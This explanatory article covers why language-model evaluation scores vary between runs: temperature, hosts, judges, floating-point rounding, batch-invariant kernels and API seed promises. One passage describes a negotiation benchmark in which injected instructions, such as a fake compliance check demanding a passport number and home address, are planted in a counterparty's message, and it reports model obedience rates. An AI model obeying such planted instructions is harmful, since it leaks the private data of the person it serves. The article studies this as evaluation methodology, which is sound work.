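# How sampling, hosting and judging affect language-model evaluations run only once

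## What does a single evaluation run measure?

To evaluate a language model, someone sends it a set of prompts, scores the outputs and reports a summary number. Companies and government institutes run evaluations to compare models, decide whether a model is ready for release, and estimate how often it does something it should not, such as helping with a crime. People can do the scoring, but automatic scoring, often by a second language model, is increasingly central to the field, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

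Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document of test results released with the model, contains a typical safety evaluation. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported the share of prompts where the response did not facilitate the harm. The share was 94.67% (a failure rate of 5.33%) through the company's programming interface, with no system prompt. It was 99.53% (a failure rate of 0.47%) on the consumer site claude.ai, which has a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that a product puts before the user's message. The ranking of models also depends on the setting. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, failed less often than Fable 5.1 on the interface, at 3.66%, but more often on claude.ai, at 1.46%.

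Each of these figures applies to one configuration, which is the full set of choices under which the evaluation runs. The choices that matter most here are the sampling settings, the host that runs the model and the judge that scores its outputs. A run is one pass over the whole prompt set under one configuration.

### From a prompt to a token

Suppose one prompt in the set asks what dose of an illegal drug to inject. The evaluation software sends it to the host, which splits the text into tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands, and for every one of them it computes a raw score as a candidate for the next position. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities:

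pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice of token more random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for a possible next action by a customer-support system. The logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 their exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and dividing each by the total of 19.125 gives the T = 1 column of this table.

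| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The logits are the same in every column. Only the temperature changes, and with it the chance that an unlikely token comes up.

The host then draws a token. It lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generates a number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. At T = 1, the host picks "look up order" if the number is 0.40 and "escalate case" if it is 0.70. A deterministic algorithm generates these random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same numbers, and therefore the same tokens, as long as the host computes the same probabilities each time.

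Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.8, the T = 1 column above would lose its last two tokens, and the first two would rescale to about 0.76 and 0.24. In greedy decoding, the host always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one. Setting the temperature to zero requests greedy decoding. Software usually treats T = 0 as a special case because the formula would divide by zero.

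The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer context, so small chance differences can grow as the reply continues. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of twenty tokens, and each draw rules out most of those still possible. The reply to the drug question might happen to open with an apology or with a heading about dosage, and the model continues from whichever opening it has produced.

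### What the host adds

The host is everything that runs the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It includes the hardware, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, and the inference engine, which is the software that loads the weights and generates text, such as vLLM or llama.cpp. Some hosts use quantization, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and cost. Many evaluators leave all of this to a provider, a company that runs the model and sells access through an interface, or use a router, a service that passes each request to one of several providers.

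An evaluator can end up with a configuration that nobody deliberately chose. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public software packages for GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Their default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and their prompt wordings also differed. But Epoch AI calls the provider the biggest source of variance in results, especially for models with publicly available weights. One cause it found was that several providers cut answers off at a lower length limit than they advertised. A truncated answer would probably be scored as wrong on a science test, but it might be scored as safe on the drug question because the dangerous part is missing.

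### The judge and the average

The finished output goes to the judge, a model or classifier that labels it, here as harmful or safe. The software also saves the prompt and output as a transcript, which another judge can label later.

The label can be a close call. In one case Anthropic describes, the model refused to name an injection dose but then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this evaluation conservatively to reveal more kinds of failure, and it flagged many responses for procedural detail even though they actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient judge could pass the same transcripts.

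*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) defines its unsafe rate as the fraction of prompt-and-response pairs that a classifier, Llama Guard, labels unsafe. It counts refusals separately, by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". A harmless response without a stock phrase counts as safe but not as a refusal, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

A precise definition of the failure rate has to allow for the random draws. Take one model and a fixed set of N prompts. Let qᵢ(c) be the probability that prompt i, sent under configuration c, ends in an output that the judge labels a failure. The failure rate is the average of these probabilities:

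R(c) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(c)

R(c) is an average over the prompts and all the random draws that the configuration c allows. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) likewise treats benchmark scores as a function of the question and a random seed. The judge is part of c, so R(c) includes the judge's mistakes.

A run with one output per prompt yields a single label yᵢ for each prompt, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the evaluator cannot observe qᵢ(c) directly. The evaluator reports the average of these labels. Over many runs that average would centre on R(c), but in any one run it can be higher or lower. The published number is therefore a noisy estimate of R(c) for a single c.

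A single run also doesn't show whether a model always fails on a few prompts or sometimes fails on many. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, one model always fails on the same ten and never on the rest, while another has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each prompt. R(c) is 10% for both. The first model produces exactly ten failures in every run, and the second produces between 7 and 13 in about three runs out of four, so a single run with ten failures is consistent with either model. Real benchmarks show milder versions of this contrast. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On one of them, word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question than on the other, and more of the variation lay between questions.

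### Random error and systematic difference

The gap between the reported average and R(c) is random error, and repetition shrinks it. A repetition is another output from the same prompt under the same configuration. For the second imaginary model, generating ten outputs per prompt instead of one would cut the typical error from three percentage points to just under one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplies the general formula. Miller treats the score on a question as a mean for that question plus a random part, and treats the questions themselves as a sample from a larger population. With n questions and K outputs per question, the variance of the average score is

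(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

where Var(x) is how much the question means differ from one another and E[σ²] is the average variance of the random part. K divides only the second term. If the question means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so even unlimited repetition removes no more than two thirds of the variance. The rest reflects the choice of questions. It matters to anyone who wants to speak about similar questions outside the set, and drops out for someone who cares only about these N prompts, which is how R(c) is defined above.

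Fixing the seed makes a run easier to reproduce but doesn't remove random error. The run is still one draw, and if that draw is unlucky, rerunning it with the same seed repeats the error. Lowering the temperature is a worse way to reduce random error, because it replaces c with another configuration that has its own failure rate. Miller advises against it unless the lower temperature is what's being studied, and Wang notes that it shifts the mean, whereas averaging over repetitions does not.

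A systematic difference is a gap between R(c₁) and R(c₂), the true rates under two configurations. Repetition doesn't change this gap, because more outputs under c₁ only bring the estimate closer to R(c₁). Anthropic's two figures for Fable 5.1 are 4.86 points apart, with stated margins of 0.73 and 0.08 points, and a larger run would just measure the gap more precisely. Seryakov's *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About* uses the physics term "systematic uncertainty" for hidden biases in an experiment's design, and offers no universal method for finding them beyond rigorously testing one's assumptions.

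An error bar may cover only some of the variation in a score. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, follows Biderman and colleagues in dividing variation into three kinds: which items the test includes, randomness from run to run, and structural choices such as prompt wording and scoring. Its 95% intervals come from resampling its 225 test items, so they cover only the first kind, as the paper states.

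The opposite mistake is to read noise as a systematic difference. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one model on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much, so that range isn't evidence that the settings had an effect.

### When a setting is a confound

A setting is a confound when it differs between the two things compared and can move the result by itself. Suppose model A runs under c₁ and model B under c₂. The measured difference then has two parts:

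R_A(c₁) − R_B(c₂) = [R_A(c₁) − R_B(c₁)] + [R_B(c₁) − R_B(c₂)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models under one configuration, which is usually what the reader wants to know. The second is the effect of the configuration on model B. Repeating the runs improves the estimate of the total but doesn't separate the two effects. They are easy to confuse when comparing published scores. Anthropic notes that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because of routine updates to the evaluation, so comparing a new model's score with an old model's score from the old card also compares two versions of the evaluation.

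With only one output per prompt, random sampling can affect the result much as a different host or judge can. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that studies comparing prompt wordings on a single output each may attribute some differences to the wording that are due to chance. Repeating the run reduces this problem, but not the effect of a different host or judge.

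A setting that is the same on both sides of a comparison can limit the conclusion without being a confound, because a difference found on one surface may not hold on another. The reversal between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is an example. A single rate with nothing to compare it to has no confounds in this sense. The temperature, host and judge used to measure it only limit how far it generalises.

Whether a difference in settings matters also depends on the question. A customer choosing between two providers, for example, wants the comparison to include the provider's effect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to score outputs with the same criteria and graders, but allows prompts and generation settings to differ between models when the aim is to find the best each can do. Its guide covers capability tests and excludes refusal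 tests, but the same reasoning applies to them. A comparison of two tuned setups is legitimate if the report describes it that way.

### Three claims

Suppose the run has produced a harmful answer to the drug question. The weakest claim this could support is that the failure can happen, meaning that qᵢ(c) is above zero for at least one prompt and one configuration. One correctly labeled transcript is enough to support that claim, without an estimate of the failure rate.

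A stronger claim is that the failure happens at a specific rate, which gives a value for R(c). The claim has to name the prompt set and the configuration, since the value has no meaning without them.

The strongest claim is that the failure happens at this rate in general, across the prompts people might send and the configurations in which they might use the model. Anyone making this claim has to specify those prompts and configurations. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the larger universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy covers more prompts, but with the same temperature, host and judge. Claims of safety can also be narrow or general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

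## How much does a score change when the same evaluation is repeated?

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, noted that few benchmark studies tried to measure this, partly because repeated experiments cost time and money. They gave six models two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and one with 5,760, and repeated each set up to 30 times. After n repeats they calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the average of another n repeats should fall 95% of the time:

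x̄ ± t · s · √(2/n)

Here x̄ is the average score so far, s is the standard deviation of the single-run scores, and t is a multiplier that is larger when n is small. The interval is √2 times as wide as an ordinary confidence interval for the average because the second batch of repeats also has random error.

With default settings, the interval on the large set narrowed to one percentage point within four repeats for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the 100-question set, two models hadn't reached that width after 30 repeats. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed reduced the variation for most models, but no combination of settings gave exactly repeatable results for every model. Blackwell and colleagues also found a small systematic difference between interfaces, with GPT-3.5 Turbo averaging 0.833 through Microsoft's and 0.840 through OpenAI's over 90 repeats.

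The answers in that study were a word or two long, but many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line.

### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies between runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check whether the agent's change to the code works. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model worked inside two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back to it. One was the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the other was the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran each pairing ten times at the temperature the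 model's developer recommends and ten times at zero. These twelve configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, the full records of an agent's attempts.

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. At its recommended temperature, for example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym solved 21.4% of the tasks in one run and 26.4% in another. The table gives the standard deviation across the ten runs, in percentage points.

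| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature zero did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairings, and in four of them the spread was larger. Those increases could be chance, because ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. But the table doesn't support setting the temperature to zero and relying on one run. The researchers ran two of the models on their own machines and reached Devstral-2 through Mistral's interface, so the result doesn't depend on a single host.

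The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If scores follow a bell curve with that spread, two runs of the same configuration will differ by two points or more about one time in three. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that papers often report improvements of two or three points from single runs.

Whether repeating an evaluation changes the ranking depends on how close the models' scores are. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions with a search tool, ten times each. Mehta simulated single-run evaluations by picking one of the ten attempts at random for every question. In 29.3% of these simulations, the models ranked differently than they did on the full data. The top two models were 1.9 points apart and the bottom two 1.5. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, scores over three rounds had standard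 deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents still came first, second and last in every round, and only agents with similar scores changed places.

### How one token changes an outcome

One of the 500 tasks asks the agent to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of Qwen3-32B on this task, both in nano-agent at temperature zero. Even at temperature zero, small numerical differences in the host's calculations can change which token ranks first, so two runs can produce different texts.

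The model's reasoning was identical in both runs for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to "search for" the class, and the other with a plan to "check" the Django source code. The first run then searched one file, whose location the model had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. The two commands returned different results, which became part of the text from which the model generated its next step. The first run put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the task failed. The second run found the right place and succeeded.

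Runs usually diverge even earlier than this. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference appeared at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, the medians were token 9 and token 32. Greedy decoding delayed the divergence by only a few dozen tokens in trajectories many thousands of tokens long, which helps explain why it had so little effect on the scores.

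Runs that split early can still reach the same result. Over five attempts by DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, about 63% of tasks had the same outcome every time, and the other 37% changed at least once (the flip rate). Mehta found that agreement between runs at the second step was little or no better than guessing at predicting whether the majority answer would be correct. In the Django case, a changed word led to a failure, but on most tasks the agent reaches the same outcome by a different route.

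In Mehta's data, questions that took more steps also produced a larger number of distinct action sequences, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 depending on the model. Part of this correlation is to be expected, because a long sequence has more places where it can differ and hard questions tend to take more steps. The pattern also fails between models. On a set of coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 53 steps and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 28, but Llama's step count varied far more from run to run. Length is therefore a reasonable warning sign of variation when comparing tasks given to one model, but a poor basis for choosing between models.

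An agent's surroundings can also change between runs. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) covers agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots, which can differ because of a clock, a notification or a slow-loading window. Over three attempts, between 11.8% and 20.4% of tasks, depending on the model, scored zero at least once and above zero at least once.

### Steadier totals, and the rates inside them

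Much smaller variation is common on tests that ask for one answer per question. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of six Arabic-language models, which their developers ran three times on each benchmark, changing only the seed. Almost 90% of the scores varied by less than one point. The main exception was AA-LCR-Ar, a test with 100 questions about long sets of documents, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 for one model. On the largest benchmarks, the standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less.

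Most of that contrast follows from the number of questions, because random error shrinks with the square root of that number. ArabicMMLU, one of the stable benchmarks, has about 14,000 questions, 140 times as many as AA-LCR-Ar. Size alone would cut a standard deviation of 3.1 points to about 0.26, close to what the developers measured. Size doesn't explain everything, though. A culture test with 180 questions had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, while scaling from AA-LCR-Ar would predict 2.3. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of any one benchmark's spread.

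A large test can still contain unstable results, because evaluators often report rates for small parts of it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent negotiates refunds, bills and sales for a person. The agent succeeds if it reaches the right outcome without breaching a duty to that person, such as by revealing private facts. In some scenarios, the other party's message contains an injected instruction, such as a fake compliance check that requires a passport number and home address. Liu ran two models on the full test set with three seeds each.

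| Model | Measure | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | Overall success | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Obeys injected instruction | 19% | 19% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Overall success | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Obeys injected instruction | 57% | 46% | 47% |

Overall success is measured over 1,435 scenarios, but the injection rate is measured over at most 205, because the test set covers 205 situations and each has only one variant with an injected instruction. If 22 scenarios change outcome, the injection rate moves by about 11 percentage points, while a rate over the whole test set would move by 1.5. Chance successes and failures also cancel out better over more scenarios.

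The small denominator probably explains only part of the variation in Qwen3.5-9B's results. Even if each of the 205 scenarios were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation between runs would be only 3.5 points, but the standard deviation of the three figures is 6.1. That may be luck, since this is the largest swing in the table, or the outcomes may not have been independent. Liu used the same schedule of seeds in every scenario, so conversations that began alike may have failed together.

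The swing is large enough to change which model ranks as most vulnerable to injection. Liu's main comparison of 17 models uses the first seed, and Qwen3.5-9B has the highest injection rate, at 57%. At the 46% or 47% it scored with other seeds, it would have ranked below two other models, at 51% and 49%, whose rates also come from single runs.

Scores for individual categories also change when an evaluation is repeated. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web software, 12.7% of 820 tasks changed between pass and fail when the model GLM-5 repeated them at temperature zero. The tasks are grouped into projects of 20, and the pass rate on one project fell from 60% to 25%.

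A model's total score can also stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web interfaces, one model passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in both of its runs. However, 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time, half changing from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. The total was a good guide to the model's average, but a developer listing the failed tasks to fix would have got a different list from each run.

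### Which scores are likely to move

Few items, outcomes near the boundary between success and failure, and long trajectories all make a score less stable. The first two appear directly in the formula for the spread. If prompt i fails with probability qᵢ, and the prompts are independent, the standard deviation of the failure rate in a run with one output per prompt is

√( Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) ) / N

A prompt that always fails or never fails adds nothing to the sum. A prompt that fails half the time adds 0.25, the maximum, and one that fails one time in a hundred adds about 0.01. The spread therefore comes from prompts with uncertain outcomes, and dividing by N, the total number of prompts, reduces it. Trajectory length isn't in the formula, but it matters to the extent that extra steps make a certain outcome uncertain.

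Often, only a minority of tasks have results that vary between repeats. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. For a score based on four attempts per task, the standard deviation was 1.01 points. It would have been 1.75 if every task had had the same chance of success. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), one agent repeated 29 scientific tasks five times, and four of those tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between repeats.

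The number of tasks that a model passes only some of the time depends on the model as well as the test, so an evaluator can't apply one model's error bar to another model's score on the same test. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, to expose variation. Over five runs, 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted 50 easier desktop tasks five times each. It always received full credit on 42, never on six, and sometimes on the other two. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) separated differences between questions from differences between attempts at the same question. On GAIA, a test for AI assistants that use tools, differences between attempts accounted for 23% to 70% of the variance, depending on the model and the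 level of difficulty.

When a failure rate is close to zero, a small difference in percentage points between runs can be a large relative difference. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 0.5% chance of producing a harmful answer. The standard deviation of the measured failure rate is only about 0.2 percentage points, but a typical run has between three and seven failures, so one run's failure rate could easily be more than twice another's.

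Of the three features, doubt about the outcome matters most, because without it the other two have no effect. GPT-6 Astra's test had only 50 items, each a task of many steps, yet its score had a standard deviation of just 1.8 points. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied the opposite case. They paired three coding agents with two models and had every pairing try 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the quality of the finished program, so almost every run had a different result, and there were no other tasks to average over. Repeated runs of one pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on the quality scale, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. In comparisons of two pairings that used the same model, with three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28%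 and 44% of the time.

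## Why do outputs differ at temperature zero with a fixed seed?

A seed fixes the random numbers that the host uses to pick tokens, but the host recomputes the token probabilities for every request, and they can differ slightly each time. In the customer-support example, "look up order" had a probability of 0.6370, so the host would pick it if the seed produced the number 0.6369. If the probability came out as 0.6368 on the next request, the host would pick "escalate case" with the same seed.

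At temperature zero, the seed has almost no effect because the host always picks the most probable token. The output can change only if a different token ranks first, which happens because computers round numbers and servers process several requests at once.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computing a logit takes many additions, and hosts usually run models with 16-bit numbers, which hold only a few digits. Between 2048 and 4096, the 16-bit format FP16 can represent only even whole numbers. If a computer adds 2048 + 1 + 1 from left to right, the first sum should be 2049, but FP16 can't represent that, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2048. The second 1 is lost in the same way, so the total is 2048. Adding 1 + 1 first gives the correct answer, 2050.

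BF16, another common 16-bit format, keeps fewer digits, so the same problem starts at 256. In the 32-bit format FP32, it starts at about 16.8 million. More digits make the errors smaller but don't remove them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. It produced 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct answer, zero.

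A small error in a logit can change the output when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers that a model gave to the same question in BF16 at temperature zero. The answers were identical up to one token, where the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so "have" was chosen instead. In the first run, the two logits were about 0.125 apart, since ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, they differed by a single rounding step.

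After such a split, each run continues from its own text, as in the Django example, and the two rarely converge again. Berk Atil and colleagues studied the problem in a 2024 paper now titled *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, and Yuan and colleagues credit them with finding that longer outputs are less consistent. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, are especially prone to these splits. Yuan and colleagues found that these models' two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities.

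### How other users' requests change an output

Rounding alone wouldn't make outputs vary if the host always added the numbers in the same order. Some operations on a graphics processor (GPU) depend on which of its many cores finishes first, but generating text with a language model usually involves none of them. Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that the order of addition changes because the cores finish at different times. The lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got bit-for-bit identical results.

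Thinking Machines Lab traces most of the variation to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together:

1. Requests from many users reach the server, which processes them in batches because this is faster than taking them one at a time.
2. For each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, the inference engine runs a kernel, a small program for the GPU. The best way to divide the work among the cores depends on the size of the batch.
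3. With a large batch, each core can work out complete sums on its own. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and then add the partial results.
4. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, and the logits shift slightly.
5. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one the host picks, and the rest of the text changes with it.

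Other users' requests affect the batch size and therefore the rounding, although no text passes between users. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same outputs. A single user can't arrange that because they can't see the other requests.

Batch size also affects outputs in other ways. *Detent* (2026) describes a system that deals with several of them to make outputs independent of the batch. It explains, for instance, that when several GPUs share a model, the method for combining their results depends on how much data the batch sends. Renting a whole machine doesn't solve the problem, because an evaluation usually sends many prompts at once, and the way they are grouped into batches can change from run to run.

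To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The 992 replies later split into dozens of versions, so most of the variation must have come after this point.

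The experiment counted differences in wording for one prompt and one model. Both birthplaces are correct, so a judge would probably have given all 80 replies the same label. The experiment shows that temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical text, but it doesn't show how much a failure rate would vary between runs.

### Removing the effect of the batch

When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. Such a kernel gives a request the same result regardless of the other requests in the batch and its position among them. Engineers achieve this by fixing the order of the additions. For example, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 items into four parts of 250 when four cores are free, and into a different number of parts when the server is busier. A batch-invariant kernel can always use parts of 256, which gives three full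 parts and one of 232, however many cores are free.

The same change makes seeds reliable at higher temperatures, because the probabilities no longer vary with the batch. The example in *Batch Invariance*, from the documentation of the inference engine vLLM, uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed.

Using a fixed order reduces speed, because that order is often not the fastest one. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable output. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server produced 56% fewer tokens per second.

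Later in 2026, *CoRun* and *BlockLock* introduced faster methods that keep most of the ordinary kernels and hold the batch shape constant, so that the kernels don't change the order of their calculations. In *BlockLock*'s tests on two Qwen3 models, vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the response time, while a fixed batch shape added 5.4% to 6.9%.

Two widely used engines, SGLang and vLLM, offer batch-invariant computation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced it in SGLang, building on the work of Thinking Machines Lab. In vLLM, it is still a beta feature that the operator has to switch on. The vLLM feature at first required NVIDIA's H-series or B-series chips, but it now also runs on older NVIDIA chips and on some from AMD and Intel. vLLM's developers list the models they have tested it on, including DeepSeek-R1 and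 gpt-oss-120b.

Batch-invariant kernels make a run repeatable on one setup. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may still give different numbers, so a laboratory with other hardware might not reproduce the original outputs.

### Using more precise numbers

Yuan and colleagues measured how much results vary when the hardware also changes. They ran four models at temperature zero in each of three number formats, under 12 settings that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 settings, in percentage points, on AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The first two models are reasoning models.

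| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

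FP32 removed nearly all the variation. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced different texts across the settings for more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

The 9.15-point figure needs some caution because AIME'24 has so few problems that each is worth 3.3 points. Even if every problem were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be only 9.1 points, so luck or a consistent effect of the hardware probably contributed. The same model's standard deviation on MATH500, which has 500 problems, was about one point. The four models are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues did not test any above 70 billion.

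FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the outputs diverged.

An evaluator can also average over the effects of rounding by generating several outputs per problem at a non-zero temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, the AIME'24 score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation across six settings of 1.72 points with 16 outputs per problem and 0.37 with 64. In FP32, the standard deviations were 1.18 and 0.74 respectively, so the more precise format no longer had a consistent advantage on this test. It still had one on MATH500, where the evaluators generated only four outputs per problem. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling repeatedly at a non-zero temperature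 if the budget allows, and using FP32 for a single run at temperature zero.

### What commercial interfaces promise

An evaluator who uses a model through a company's interface can still average over many outputs, but can't choose the kernels or the number format. Whether they can repeat a single output depends on the settings the company offers.

OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (November 2023) presented two new features. OpenAI promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" with the first, a seed setting. The second, the system fingerprint, is a code returned with each reply that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. If the fingerprint changes between two requests, a change on OpenAI's side may explain a difference in the outputs. A matching fingerprint doesn't rule out a cause on OpenAI's side, because the batch can vary while the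 configuration stays the same.

OpenAI has since deprecated both features, which usually means it plans to withdraw them. On its current reference page, *Create chat completion*, OpenAI still promises a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed, but warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Google Cloud makes almost the same promise, with the same warning, in *Content generation parameters*. Cohere, another model developer, tells customers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, though an update to the model may end this.

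Anthropic warns in its Ruby library documentation that results won't be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. On several of its recent models, customers can't request temperature zero at all. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default. Claude Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1.0 on Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit the setting.

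OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Claude 5 Sonnet without returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An evaluator who requested temperature zero there could report the results as greedy decoding when the model had actually sampled its tokens.

### What an exactly repeatable run leaves open

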